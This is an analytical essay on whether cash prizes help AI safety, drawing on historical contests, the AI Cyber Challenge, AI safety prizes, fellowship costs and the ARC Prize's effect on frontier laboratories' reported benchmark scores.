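Money alone did not bring good entries to cholera prizes. In the nineteenth century, the Russian government offered 25,000 rubles for the best treatise on treating the disease and had to examine 125 entries, none of them practicable. A French prize of 100,000 francs for a cure or a way to prevent epidemics stayed largely unclaimed well into the twentieth century. Doctors at first did not know what caused cholera, and a larger prize would not have given them that knowledge. A sponsor offering a large sum for "solving alignment"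 could easily receive many similarly unusable entries.

The disagreement extends to the agricultural shows. Khan cites Samuel Sidney, who studied prizes for ten years and concluded in 1862 that even the Royal Agricultural Society had failed to develop truly significant inventions. Brunt and colleagues found that almost two-thirds of the inventions on a later list of important farm machinery had been entered in the society's shows. Both claims could be true, since inventors may have entered machines they would have built anyway.

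On balance, the history suggests that recognition can draw people who have something to gain from it, even when the cash does not cover their costs. It is much weaker evidence that small prizes produce important work.

### Experiments with rewards

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who is offered what. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani had more than 500 software developers spend ten days on the same algorithmic problem. Developers who preferred competing to working in a team put in about twice as much effort as an equally skilled group that had not been selected for this preference. The difference held after the researchers accounted for cash incentives.

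A contest that people choose to enter probably already selects for those who enjoy competing. A small prize may therefore be enough to attract them, while a much larger one would go partly to people who dislike competing. However, ten days of programming is very different from a year of alignment research, and few people can afford to spend a year on something just because they like contests.

Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons compared two ways of dividing a fixed sum in an innovation contest run with a large life sciences company. Some contestants competed for one prize, and others for the same total shared among the ten best entries. The single prize produced significantly more novel work, and the difference was larger for teams than for individuals.

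This result seems to conflict with the agricultural shows, where more prizes meant more entrants, but the two studies measured different things. Several awards are probably better for attracting many newcomers, and a single large award for getting an unusual idea. Both groups in the experiment competed for money, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the cash from the effect of the distinction of being the only winner.

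A typical AI safety prize is too small for how the money is divided to matter much to laboratory staff. To enter, they would have to value the recognition more than the money.

### What the Ansari X Prize proves

Advocates of prizes often cite the Ansari X Prize to show that entrants will spend far more than they can win. It offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a crewed craft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. SpaceShipOne won it in October 2004. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen reportedly spent about $25 million on the craft, so the prize covered about 40% of that.

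The total spent by all teams is less certain. Brunt and colleagues repeat the claim that 26 teams spent over $100 million, but only in passing and without citing a source. That would average about $3.8 million per team, or $3 million for each of the 25 losing teams if SpaceShipOne cost $25 million. Those averages are believable for small aerospace companies, though a few well-funded teams could account for most of the money.

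The $100 million total also depends on what the teams counted. A team's figure would be too high if it valued volunteers' time at commercial rates or reported a sponsor's pledge as money spent. Teams looking for investors had a reason to appear well funded, and an organisation that runs prizes has little reason to correct them. Without each team's accounts, the total is best treated as a rough estimate.

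Even an exact total would not show how much spending the prize caused. Allen could afford to build a spacecraft without a prize, and Richard Branson's Virgin Group agreed to license the technology days before the prize flights. If Allen would have spent his $25 million anyway, the prize brought in at most $75 million, and its leverage falls from ten to 7.5. If the teams would have spent 90% of the total anyway, the sponsor's $10 million brought in only $10 million of work, a leverage of one.

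The truth is probably between those cases, but nobody can say where without knowing what the teams would have done otherwise. Still, leverage well above one suggests that entrants wanted more than the prize money. In spaceflight, that included fame and the chance of a tourist business. An AI safety prize can offer fame but seldom paying customers, so its sponsor would be unwise to budget for leverage of ten.

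Entrants will sometimes compete for very little expected cash, even when they have no plans to build a business. Netflix offered $1 million in 2006 for an algorithm that improved its predictions, and Khan puts the number of entrants at about 27,000, which works out to about $37 in prize money per entrant. Netflix later reported that the winning code had limited benefit, partly because its market had changed.

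### What employers and visa officers learn from a win

Employers and funders often can't judge a technical result themselves, so they rely on someone else's assessment. An award helps them if strong researchers are much more likely to win it than weak ones. Suppose a share *q* of entrants are strong, and judges give awards to a fraction *a* of the strong entrants and a fraction *b* of the weak ones. The chance that a winner is strong is then:

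qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

If 10% of entrants are strong and judges reward half of the strong entrants and 5% of the weak ones, a winner has a 53% chance of being strong. If judges reward 25% of the weak entrants instead, the chance falls to 18%. If they reward only 5% of the weak entrants but 30% of the field is strong, it rises to 81%.

The formula does not include the amount of prize money, which matters only if it draws a stronger field or pays for better judging. Awarding few prizes does not make an award good evidence of talent either, because a lottery can also have very few winners. The AI Worldviews Contest rewarded 4% of its entries, SafeBench about 8% and the ELK contest, counting only full prizes, 16%, but these percentages do not show which award is the best evidence.

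Some historical awards were poor evidence of talent. Khan found that an elite education, such as a degree from Oxford or Cambridge, doubled a great British inventor's chance of receiving a prize, while specialised scientific training made no significant difference. Wealthier exhibitors at American industrial fairs were more likely to win gold and silver medals. Khan also found, in *Going for Gold* (2021), that awards at Massachusetts fairs between 1837 and 1874 were unrelated to an invention's commercial success.

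AI safety is a small field where judges and entrants often know each other, so favouritism could affect its prizes too. Organisers can hide entrants' names, but judges may still recognise a familiar style or research programme. Automatic scoring avoids most of this favouritism. When Gray Swan counts how many times a contestant broke an AI agent, an employer can see what the person did without relying on a judge's opinion, but still learns little about whether that person could design a defence.

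Visa officers have even less technical knowledge and rely more on formal credentials. Applicants for the US O-1A visa, which is for people with extraordinary ability in fields such as science and business, usually need three of eight kinds of evidence. These include winning nationally or internationally recognised prizes and judging other people's work. Austin, in his comment on OscarD's essay, says that both winning and judging prizes help with visas. A prize that nobody outside AI safety has heard of may count for little, however much it pays. US federal prizes also suit visa applicants poorly, because foreign researchers can't win the cash unless they are permanent residents.

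The value of such a signal depends on the entrant's career stage. If an award raises a graduate student's chance of getting a particular job by ten percentage points, and the job pays $150,000 a year more than the alternative, the award is worth an expected $15,000 in the first year, not counting any prize money. The signal is worth less to a senior laboratory researcher, who already has such a job. Small prizes should therefore appeal most to capable people without credentials, provided they hear about the contest and have time to enter.

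### What researchers learn from a purse

By announcing a prize, sponsors also signal which areas may be promising. Brunt and colleagues tested this by studying inventors who patented farm machinery but never entered the society's contests. In the years when prizes rotated, a gold medal for a category was associated with 36% more patents worth renewing among these outsiders, after accounting for prize money. Since these inventors weren't competing for the medal, the researchers suggest that they used the prize schedule to find promising areas. Prizes may have a similar effect in science, where topics that win major awards later grow faster than comparable ones, according to Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*.

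Outsiders will respond only if they believe the sponsor. Announcing that a problem matters commits a government to almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of the government's priorities. Setting aside money is stronger evidence because the government gives up other uses for it. US agencies must have the whole purse before they announce a prize, which is inconvenient but makes the announcement more credible. A plan to buy the winning tool is stronger evidence still. CSET describes a US defence contest, the Cyber Innovators Challenge, that offered only $350,000 in prizes but could lead to further agreements with the Defense Department.

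The sponsor must also pay when somebody meets the conditions. John Harrison, the clockmaker now credited with working out how to find longitude at sea, struggled for decades with the board that ran Britain's longitude prize and was eventually paid by another source. Khan argues that refusing a deserved award lowers everyone's expectations of the next one. Withholding an award that nobody has earned need not do the same damage. The Royal Agricultural Society found none of the sheaf-binding machines good enough for its gold medal in 1877, kept the contest open and gave the medal to an improved machine a year later.

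A small prize can suggest that the sponsor considers the work a low priority when researchers know it could easily have paid more. CSET counted 27 prize competitions in AI and cybersecurity run by US agencies in 2024, worth about $36 million in total. The Defense Department offered 91% of the money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops methods for testing AI, ran one contest worth $17,500. Someone comparing only these figures would conclude that the government cares far more about military uses than about testing.

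A small prize may not mean that a government considers the subject unimportant, because prizes are a tiny part of what governments spend. US agencies awarded about $243 million in prizes between 2010 and 2020, roughly $1 for every $5,000 of federal research and development spending. A government that offers $100,000 for a safety test while spending tens of millions on grants for the same subject shows that it takes the subject seriously. If $100,000 is all it spends, researchers have good reason to think the prize is mainly for publicity.

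The size of the cash prize matters less when researchers can see what else the sponsor has put into the contest. A government could offer a modest award along with access to unreleased models, expert judges and a commitment to use the winning test. Researchers could then see that it had spent scarce staff time and negotiated with laboratories, which is harder to do for show than issuing a press release.

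### Does prestige need cash?

Austin thinks entrants are drawn mainly by prestige. He considers the book review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten very good at finding talented writers, and was disappointed by the results of Open Philanthropy contests that offered much larger prizes. This is one person's impression of contests that asked for different kinds of writing. The blog also had a large readership before it offered any prize, so winners gained an audience that a new sponsor couldn't provide.

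Chris Leong replied that money can help to bootstrap prestige, which applies to sponsors who start without such an audience. A large prize gives journalists something to report and may persuade strong researchers to take a first contest seriously. If they enter, winning becomes more impressive, and the next contest may need less cash. The risk is that the sponsor pays for a year of attention, attracts a weak field and has nothing to build on for the next contest.

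The Royal Agricultural Society's history fits the bootstrapping view reasonably well. The society relied more on cash in its early decades and gave more medals later, when its awards were well known. But it made this change because its finances were tight. It also had other sources of prestige from the beginning, including a royal charter in 1840, so its history cannot show that cash created the prestige.

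For a new AI safety prize, the two views lead to different budgets. A sponsor with $1 million who agrees with Austin might put $200,000 into awards and the rest into judges, publicity and access to models. A sponsor who agrees with Leong might put $800,000 into the first year's awards and hope to reduce them later. The agricultural evidence favours the first plan if the sponsor already has a strong reputation, as a national research agency or leading scientific academy would. An unknown charity has more reason to spend heavily on the first awards, though it might do better still to persuade a respected institution to run the prize.

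## Do prizes bring new people into AI safety?

Some prizes have brought people into a field and kept them there. The best example is the three DARPA driverless car contests, which trained many of the engineers who went on to build the industry. However, most of them were already roboticists or engineering students, and companies paid them to stay. In AI safety, contest winners have often worked on the subject before entering.

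### From desert races to Google

DARPA's first race for driverless vehicles, in 2004, attracted teams from universities and companies as well as hobbyists. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best covered about seven of the 142 miles. No team won the $1 million prize, and DARPA doubled it and ran the race again the next year. Stanford's car won the 2005 race, and Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) reports that five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, two of them from Carnegie Mellon.

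DARPA moved the contest to a mock town with traffic for the 2007 Urban Challenge. Carnegie Mellon won $2 million, Stanford $1 million and Virginia Tech $500,000, which brought DARPA's total prize payments over the three contests to $5.5 million. DARPA also gave eleven teams up to $1 million each to prepare for the 2007 event. Carmakers covered some other costs. Volkswagen supplied the car that Stanford converted for 2005, and General Motors backed Carnegie Mellon's winning entry in 2007.

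Google then hired several of the leading contestants. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, launched Google's driverless-car project in 2009. By 2010 the project had also taken on Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon, Mike Montemerlo from Stanford and Anthony Levandowski, who had built a self-driving motorcycle, according to Business Insider's *How Google's self-driving car project rose from a crazy idea*. A paper on Stanford's 2007 car has 25 authors, according to a Stanford publication list. At least four of them worked on Google's project: Thrun, Montemerlo, Levandowski and Dmitri Dolgov, who later became co-chief executive of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project.

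Others started companies. Shift Magazine (2019) reports that Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the driverless-car company Cruise, helped build a self-driving pickup for the 2004 race as an undergraduate. Kevin Peterson, from Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team, co-founded a company that made delivery robots. The magazine looked for founders with a DARPA connection, so its list cannot show what share of contestants stayed in the field.

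The prize money could not have supported these careers for long. According to documents from a later lawsuit, Google spent about $1.1 billion on the project between 2009 and 2015, or 200 times what DARPA had paid in prizes. Levandowski writes that Google was the only customer of his company, 510 Systems, for 18 months.

The races probably changed some careers without turning outsiders into roboticists. Urmson was already a graduate student in robotics, and his team's leader ran a robotics centre. The effect on Thrun is clearer, since Business Insider says he began research on driverless vehicles at Stanford, where he led the team that won in 2005. The race could have mattered even more to an undergraduate like Vogt. Sponsors who want to repeat this success in AI safety should probably look for students and for researchers in neighbouring fields, and they will need someone to employ the recruits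 afterwards.

### Who reached the AI Cyber Challenge final

The AI Cyber Challenge offered more money and chose its finalists in a semifinal in August 2024. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts 42 entrants, seven of whom advanced. In the final a year later, their systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenges based on real software. Each system earned points for proving that a flaw existed, fixing it and correctly assessing reports of other flaws. It could earn more by linking its findings, and lost points for mistakes and delay.

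| Finalist | Background | Final score | Prize money, both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities | 392.8 | $6 million |
| Trail of Bits | Company | 219.4 | $5 million |
| Theori | Company | 210.7 | $3.5 million |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | Academic | 153.7 | $2 million |
| Shellphish | Academic | 135.9 | $2 million |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Academic | 105.0 | $2 million |
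| Lacrosse | Company | 9.6 | $2 million |

At least five of the seven teams already worked in computer security. Trail of Bits is a security company, and Theori had won the finals of the DEF CON hacking contest eight times, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Shellphish had come third in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. Members of Lacrosse had published work on automatically finding and repairing software flaws as early as 2013. Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, told Georgia Tech (2025) that the team had entered "as hackers" who were sceptical of AI.

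Kim said the contest had convinced them that large language models were useful. DARPA's programme manager also said participants had gone from doubting the models to using them. If the contest caused this change, it brought security experts into AI, which is close to what an AI safety sponsor would want. But the models got much better between 2023 and 2025, and many programmers who never entered a contest changed their minds too.

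The universities brought in some people earlier in their careers. Sangdon Park, a professor at the Korean university POSTECH, led a group that worked on software repairs and included two of his students. Park writes in *DARPA AIxCC Winner!* (2025) that his graduate school supplied the group's chips. A student without a professor on the team would have found it much harder to take part.

### What the finalists spent and produced

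Sponsors paid for compute in the final, so it was not a serious barrier. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model credits, or $945,000 across all seven teams. Together they spent only $359,000 of it, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Trail of Bits spent $39,600, and Team Atlanta spent about $263 per point scored, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025*. At that rate, Team Atlanta spent roughly $103,000 in total.

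Teams spent much more to reach the final. Microsoft's *From research to reality* reports that Team Atlanta used over 100 billion tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process) on a single OpenAI model during the contest. The contest also took two years of research and engineering, which Zhang and colleagues note carried a risk of burnout. A prize can lose recruits if the work exhausts them, particularly when a technical failure wipes out most of their score.

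Such failures were common. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and stopped working early in the final. Trail of Bits and Theori also stopped making much progress partway through, probably because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues ran simpler tools under laboratory conditions and found that ordinary automated testing could detect 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They estimate that a team with basic tools and reliable engineering could have finished in the top three.

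The final therefore rewarded people who could keep a large system running. This favours established teams, although one of the smallest, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, came fourth with software that was over 90% "vibe-coded" (written mostly by AI). Coding tools have improved since then, so small teams of newcomers may now find it easier to enter similar contests.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%, up from 37% in the semifinal) and fixed 43. DARPA initially reported that they had also found 18 flaws nobody had planted, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Zhang and colleagues had access to the full competition data, but they include finalists and organisers. Their study also received funding from ARPA-H and a gift from Team Atlanta, so their judgement that the contest produced real technical advances is not independent.

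People who did not enter the competition can build on the finalists' open-source systems, but these were designed for large cloud clusters and would be expensive for a volunteer to run.

Companies have again hired some of the winners. Kim is now a vice-president at Microsoft, on leave from Georgia Tech. His new security research group includes other former members of Team Atlanta, according to Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft*. Their work is similar to what they did for the contest. But Kim already worked at Samsung Research as well as Georgia Tech, so in his case the prize may have helped one technology company recruit from another.

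DARPA also offered finalists support to commercialise their work, according to Team Atlanta's report on its system, *ATLANTIS* (2025). Trail of Bits and Theori told reporters that their winnings would help fund future projects. Small companies can use such winnings to keep their staff on a problem after the contest ends.

### What became of AI safety winners

The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest gave 32 full prizes, but some of the winners were already in the field. Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar and Vikrant Varma won a prize for a joint proposal while working at DeepMind. The money might have encouraged them to spend time on this problem, but it did not recruit them to AI safety.

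Tomasz Korbak, one of the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, was already part of the group of researchers that the prize was meant to expand. Shortly before the contest opened, he had published a paper with Ethan Perez, one of its organisers. His later work at the UK AI Security Institute therefore does not show that the prize recruited someone new.

Another winner, Gabriel Recchia, later won $3,000 in a contest on how AI might automate philosophy and wisdom. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* also names Chris Leong, who was already active in AI safety, as the winner of $4,000. Repeat winners suggest that contests can keep people engaged, but counting them once for each contest they win will overstate the number of people recruited.

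The AI Alignment Awards of 2022–23 came closer to bringing in outsiders. They offered prizes of up to $100,000 for work on how to build an AI system that will let people shut it down, and on how to stop a system from learning the wrong goal in training. More than 100 people or teams entered. One winner was Elliott Thornley, an Oxford philosopher who has since published several papers on the shutdown problem. But he also held a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety in 2023, which could explain his change of subject at least as well as the prize.

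SafeBench mostly rewarded established research groups. Its eight winners included AgentDojo, an ETH Zurich test of whether attackers can hijack AI agents, and Cybench, a Stanford test of hacking skills. Both teams published their work in 2024, months before the February 2025 deadline. The prize may have persuaded them to improve or publicise their tests, but researchers at leading universities had other reasons to write these papers.

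Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest is poor evidence on whether prizes bring in new people, because it accepted essays that were already published. The contest launched in March 2023, but essays from as early as September 2022 were eligible. Some entrants may have written these earlier essays with the contest in mind, since Open Philanthropy had said during 2022 that one was coming. Accepting them made sense given the contest's stated purpose of finding the best arguments.

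AI safety prizes may have recruited people whom these examples miss. A student who won $5,000 and took a safety job three years later would be much harder to notice than a well-known researcher. But a list of successful winners is very weak evidence that prizes recruit people unless it includes what the winners were doing before they entered.

### Contests that double as job interviews

Some sponsors use contests to find staff. Dwarkesh's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* offered $20,000 in 2026 for essays of up to 1,000 words, and he said he wanted to hire a research collaborator. He explained that a job advertisement would bring in 1,000 résumés that told him little about who could make sense of a complicated technical argument. He encouraged people without expertise in the subject to enter.

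Entrants submitted more than 600 essays, or one for every $33 of prize money. Reading them all once at 250 words a minute would take about 40 hours, which is a lot of work for one hire but feasible. Entrants could write an essay in a weekend without quitting a job or paying for computing power, which makes the format unusually open to people with little money.

Some of the winners were not obvious candidates for the job. Dwarkesh gave first prize to Jassi Pannu, an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins who works on biosecurity, and second prize to Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize. Third prize went to a master's student in public policy at Harvard. Dwarkesh did not mention a hire when he announced the results. He could still have found his collaborator among the other entrants, since the person who wrote the best essay need not be the best available employee.

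The essay is also a weaker test than it used to be. Dwarkesh allowed entrants to use AI for research and chose questions he thought AI answered badly, but a reader still accused one winner of submitting a chatbot's work. The accusation may be false, but an employer who can't tell who wrote an essay learns much less from it. A short interview or a supervised exercise would help.

In a comment on OscarD's essay, Austin gives a more successful example. The prediction market company Manifold and the newsletter ChinaTalk ran an essay competition together, and he believes they hired the winner as an editor. This was only one hire, and it was in publishing. The competition probably worked because an employer with a vacancy was already reading the entries.

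Another difficulty is that someone who becomes interested in AI through a contest may end up making systems more capable instead of safer, which Rethink Priorities lists as a risk of large alignment prizes. Erdil was among the winners of an earlier contest on AI progress, which had just over 20 entries, according to Metaculus. He later worked at the research group Epoch AI and then co-founded Mechanize, which builds training environments and tests for coding agents. There is no evidence that the earlier prize caused any of this.

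### Who would have come anyway?

A prize recruits someone to AI safety only if they do safety work that they would not have done without it. Suppose 100 people enter a contest, and 30 of them work in AI safety two years later. If 25 of those 30 were already in the field or about to join it, the prize recruited at most five people, and counting all 30 would overestimate its effect at least sixfold.

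Marie Buhl, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, argued that a big prize would have much impact only if a large share of entrants came from outside alignment. She also doubted that money would attract the best of them, since people with established careers in computer science already earn a good deal and would give up a lot by switching. This concern applies less to students, for whom a small contest may be the first reason to read about AI safety.

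According to Rethink Priorities, organisers at the Center for AI Safety found in earlier contests that people were much more likely to take part when the topic was within mainstream research. The resulting advice is to wait until a well-cited paper has set out a problem before offering a very large prize for solving it. Waiting would make it easier for outsiders to enter, but the newest and most neglected problems would get no help from prizes.

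Sponsors learn even less about the people who lose. Zhang and colleagues studied the seven finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge, but not the other 35 entrants. Some of those may have kept working on AI and security, and others may have given up after a year of unpaid effort. When 90% of entrants lose, what happens to them could easily matter more for recruitment than what happens to the winners.

Losers may also be as talented as winners. Schukraft wrote of the AI Worldviews Contest that a different panel of judges could reasonably have chosen different winners. A sponsor that contacts only the winners may therefore miss equally promising researchers whom it has already paid to find.

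People who never enter a contest are the hardest to study. A contest that requires months of work or expensive experiments will exclude many people who lack savings, a research grant or access to chips. Paying finalists early, as the AI Cyber Challenge did, helps only those who can afford to reach the final. Small payments for promising outlines would reach more people.

### Prizes against fellowships

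A fellowship is the obvious alternative for a sponsor who wants more researchers. It pays people while they learn, and usually gives them a supervisor. The fair comparison is the cost of each lasting recruit:

cost per lasting recruit = total cost / (participants still in the field − those who would have been there anyway)

Anthropic's fellowship terms imply a cost of about $125,000 per fellow for four months, including compute. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, reports that around 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. If the same share of Anthropic's fellows stayed in the field, and half of those who stayed would have joined it anyway, the fellowship would add 0.4 recruits per fellow, at a cost of about $312,000 per recruit.

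On that assumption, SafeBench's $250,000 purse would cost less per lasting recruit than the fellowship if just one of the people behind its nearly one hundred submissions stayed in the field. This low threshold is the best argument for using small prizes to recruit, but it leaves out the cost of judging, publicity and administration. Rethink Priorities assumed that a $1 million pilot alignment prize would have operating costs ten times as large as the purse. At the same ratio, SafeBench would cost $2.75 million in total and would need about nine lasting recruits to match the fellowship.

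These numbers are too uncertain to justify choosing between a prize and a fellowship. The share of fellows who would have joined anyway is a guess, and nine-tenths of the contest's cost in the second case comes from an assumption about a much more ambitious prize. In 2022 Rethink Priorities said funders still needed information about how well existing safety prizes had worked.

A sponsor could get much better evidence cheaply. It could ask all entrants for their occupation when they register and again two years later. To estimate how many would have joined the field anyway, it could advertise the contest at a randomly chosen half of a list of universities and compare how many students from each half later take safety jobs. The effect might be too small to detect in one contest, but several sponsors could pool their results.

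Contests and fellowships can also be combined. A contest can find people whom a fellowship's selectors would overlook because they lack the right degree or contacts, and a fellowship can then give them an income and a supervisor. A sponsor with $500,000 would probably recruit more people by running a $100,000 contest and then funding three fellowships for promising entrants, including some who did not win, than by offering a $500,000 prize. The contest and fellowships would cost about $475,000 before administration.

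## Can a small purse change what laboratories work on?

A contest can influence laboratories that never enter it, even if they don't want the prize money or aren't eligible for it. Its sponsor has to choose a problem, decide how to score the answers and publish a ranking. If enough outsiders adopt the scoring method, customers, job candidates and journalists can use it to compare laboratories, which gives a laboratory with a low score a reason to raise it.

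The main recent example is the ARC Prize, which rewards capability rather than safety. One stated goal of the foundation that runs it, also called ARC Prize, is to speed up the discovery of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A safety sponsor would not want to copy that goal, but it might want to attract the same attention from companies whose budgets are thousands of times larger than the contest's purse.

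### A contest built on puzzles

The contest grew out of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. The table combines the history in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) with the purses that ARC Prize lists for the last two contests.

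| Year | Test | Purse | Teams | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | $20,000 | 913 | About 20% |
| 2022 and 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | $100,000 each | – | – |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Over $1 million | 1,430 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder) | $1 million | 1,455 | 24% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | $2 million | – | Results due 4 December |

The purse was over fifty times larger in 2024 than in 2020, but only 57% more teams entered. The extra money may still have helped draw attention to the contest, which a count of teams would not measure.

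The foundation also pays out much less than it advertises. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists awards for that year totaling less than $140,000, and nobody reached the 85% score needed for the grand prize. The top-scoring team won $25,000, but it came from the chipmaker NVIDIA and presumably did not enter for the money.

Winners must publish their code, so entrants can build on each other's work. NVIDIA's team, for example, started from the winning entry of 2024. The best paper of 2025 won its author $50,000. It described a model with only 7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a commercial model's size, that scored 45% on the original puzzles. The foundation received 90 papers that year, up from 47 the year before, so the contest has influenced what some outsiders study.

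### Rules that keep the best models out

ARC-AGI-3, new in 2026, replaces the grids with simple video games that have no instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. A system's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline:

score = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more.

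According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, $700,000 of the 2026 purse is for the older test, including $150,000 for the first entry to reach 85%. A pre-launch version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists another $700,000 for a perfect score on the games, $75,000 for the top scores and $75,000 in awards partway through the contest. If those figures still hold, about $450,000 is left for papers.

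Frontier laboratories can't use their best models to win the prize money for scores. Entries run without internet access, which rules out GPT and Claude, and entrants must release their work for anyone to reuse. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that an entry must also finish all the games within nine hours on a single NVIDIA graphics card. To compete, a laboratory would have to give away a model small enough to fit on that card.

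Scores under these limits have been low. In the first round of mid-contest awards, which closed at the end of June, ARC Prize divided $37,500 among three entrants, all of whom used small, freely available models. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 1.21 out of 100, and the runner-up scored 0.87. In his own preprint, Banwait, an independent researcher, reports a score of 16.53 for a later entry that uses ordinary code to describe the objects on the screen before the model decides what to do. The final ranking could differ.

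### How laboratories got involved anyway

Laboratories take part through a separate leaderboard. ARC Prize tests their models on "semi-private" tasks, which are unpublished but could leak because testing sends them to the companies' servers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that attempt the puzzles, notes that leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have official scores only on this set. According to Chollet and colleagues, those three companies and xAI all reported ARC results in the documents they published with new models in 2025.

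When the ARC-AGI-3 games launched in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 0.26% for frontier AI and 100% for humans. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and the company objected in public. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the low scores had puzzled staff, since the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. It attributes the difference to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. OpenAI's own harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations.

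In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% on one that uses the memory features OpenAI designed, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the 99.9%.

These episodes are good evidence that OpenAI cares about the score. Its staff diagnosed a bad result, argued about it in public and then advertised a good one, even though they could not claim the test's prize money. OpenAI most likely cares because customers, investors and potential recruits also see the ranking.

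### What a laboratory spends on its score

Testing a model can cost more than winning would pay. ARC Prize published the costs of twelve test runs of GPT-6 Astra, which ranged from about $17,000 to $50,000 each. The cheapest run on the standard harness cost $26,098, more than the $25,000 that the top-scoring team won in 2025. The twelve runs together cost about $359,000, or 18% of the 2026 purse.

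Those are the costs of testing a finished model. OpenAI's spending on making the model better at such games is unknown, but it could easily exceed the purse. If each employee costs roughly £2.3 million a year, the average suggested by OpenAI's British accounts, ten people working on the score for three months would cost about £5.75 million. $2 million is roughly what OpenAI paid Microsoft for compute every hour in 2025.

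Much of that work would be useful to the company even without the prize. A model that can work out an unfamiliar game may also be better at using unfamiliar software, a skill customers pay for. Not all of a laboratory's spending on these skills can therefore be attributed to the prize.

### Did the research change, or only the reporting?

There is some evidence that commercial models have been trained on ARC puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data probably included a lot of ARC material. They can't tell whether Google included it deliberately, and the puzzles have been on the web for years.

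A laboratory could do this deliberately without much difficulty. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which the laboratory asks a model to write and solve new puzzles, checks the answers automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process. Millions of practice puzzles could cover most of what a hidden test is likely to contain.

Whether the contest changed the direction of research is much less clear. Models did badly on the original puzzles until late 2024, when OpenAI's systems that reason at length before answering first did well. OpenAI had strong reasons to build such systems for mathematics and programming, with or without the contest. Laboratories may also have started to report ARC results mainly because their scores had improved.

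The ARC puzzles might have spread without the purse, though more slowly. OpenAI's launch page gives the ARC score no more prominence than a score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that became well known without a contest on this scale.

### What happens to topics that win prizes

One contest can't settle how much prizes affect research. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied 405 prizes and found that scientific topics grow faster after winning major awards. They linked the prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. A topic counted as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it.

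The researchers matched each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had not won. The matched topics had grown in the same way over the ten years before the prize on six measures, including the number of papers, citations and new researchers, so any later difference was not simply a continuation of a visible trend. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were well ahead on all six measures.

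| Measure, ten years after the prize | Lead over matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers published | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25% |
| Scientists who kept working on the topic | 55% |
| Scientists new to the topic | 37% |
| Star scientists from the wider discipline | 47% |

Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing for the first time. Extra research grants do not seem to explain the growth. In a subsample of 2,853 topics with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, grants stayed about the same before and after the prize.

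Prize money made very little difference. About 45% of the prizes included cash, and after adjusting for other features of the prize, topics that won them had only 1.9% more growth in citations than topics that won prizes without cash. A prize specific to one discipline was associated with 5.3% more growth. The strongest predictor was how recently the winner had started working on the topic. This is encouraging for a sponsor with a small budget, but these prizes recognized work already done, so the result may not apply to a contest in which entrants must pay for their own work.

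### Causing growth or spotting it

Jin and colleagues describe the link as non-causal. Matching topics on past growth removes the simplest explanation, that committees pick whatever is already growing fastest. But committee members are experts who hear about results before the citations appear. If they are good at recognising topics that are about to grow quickly, those topics would outgrow their matches even without the prize.

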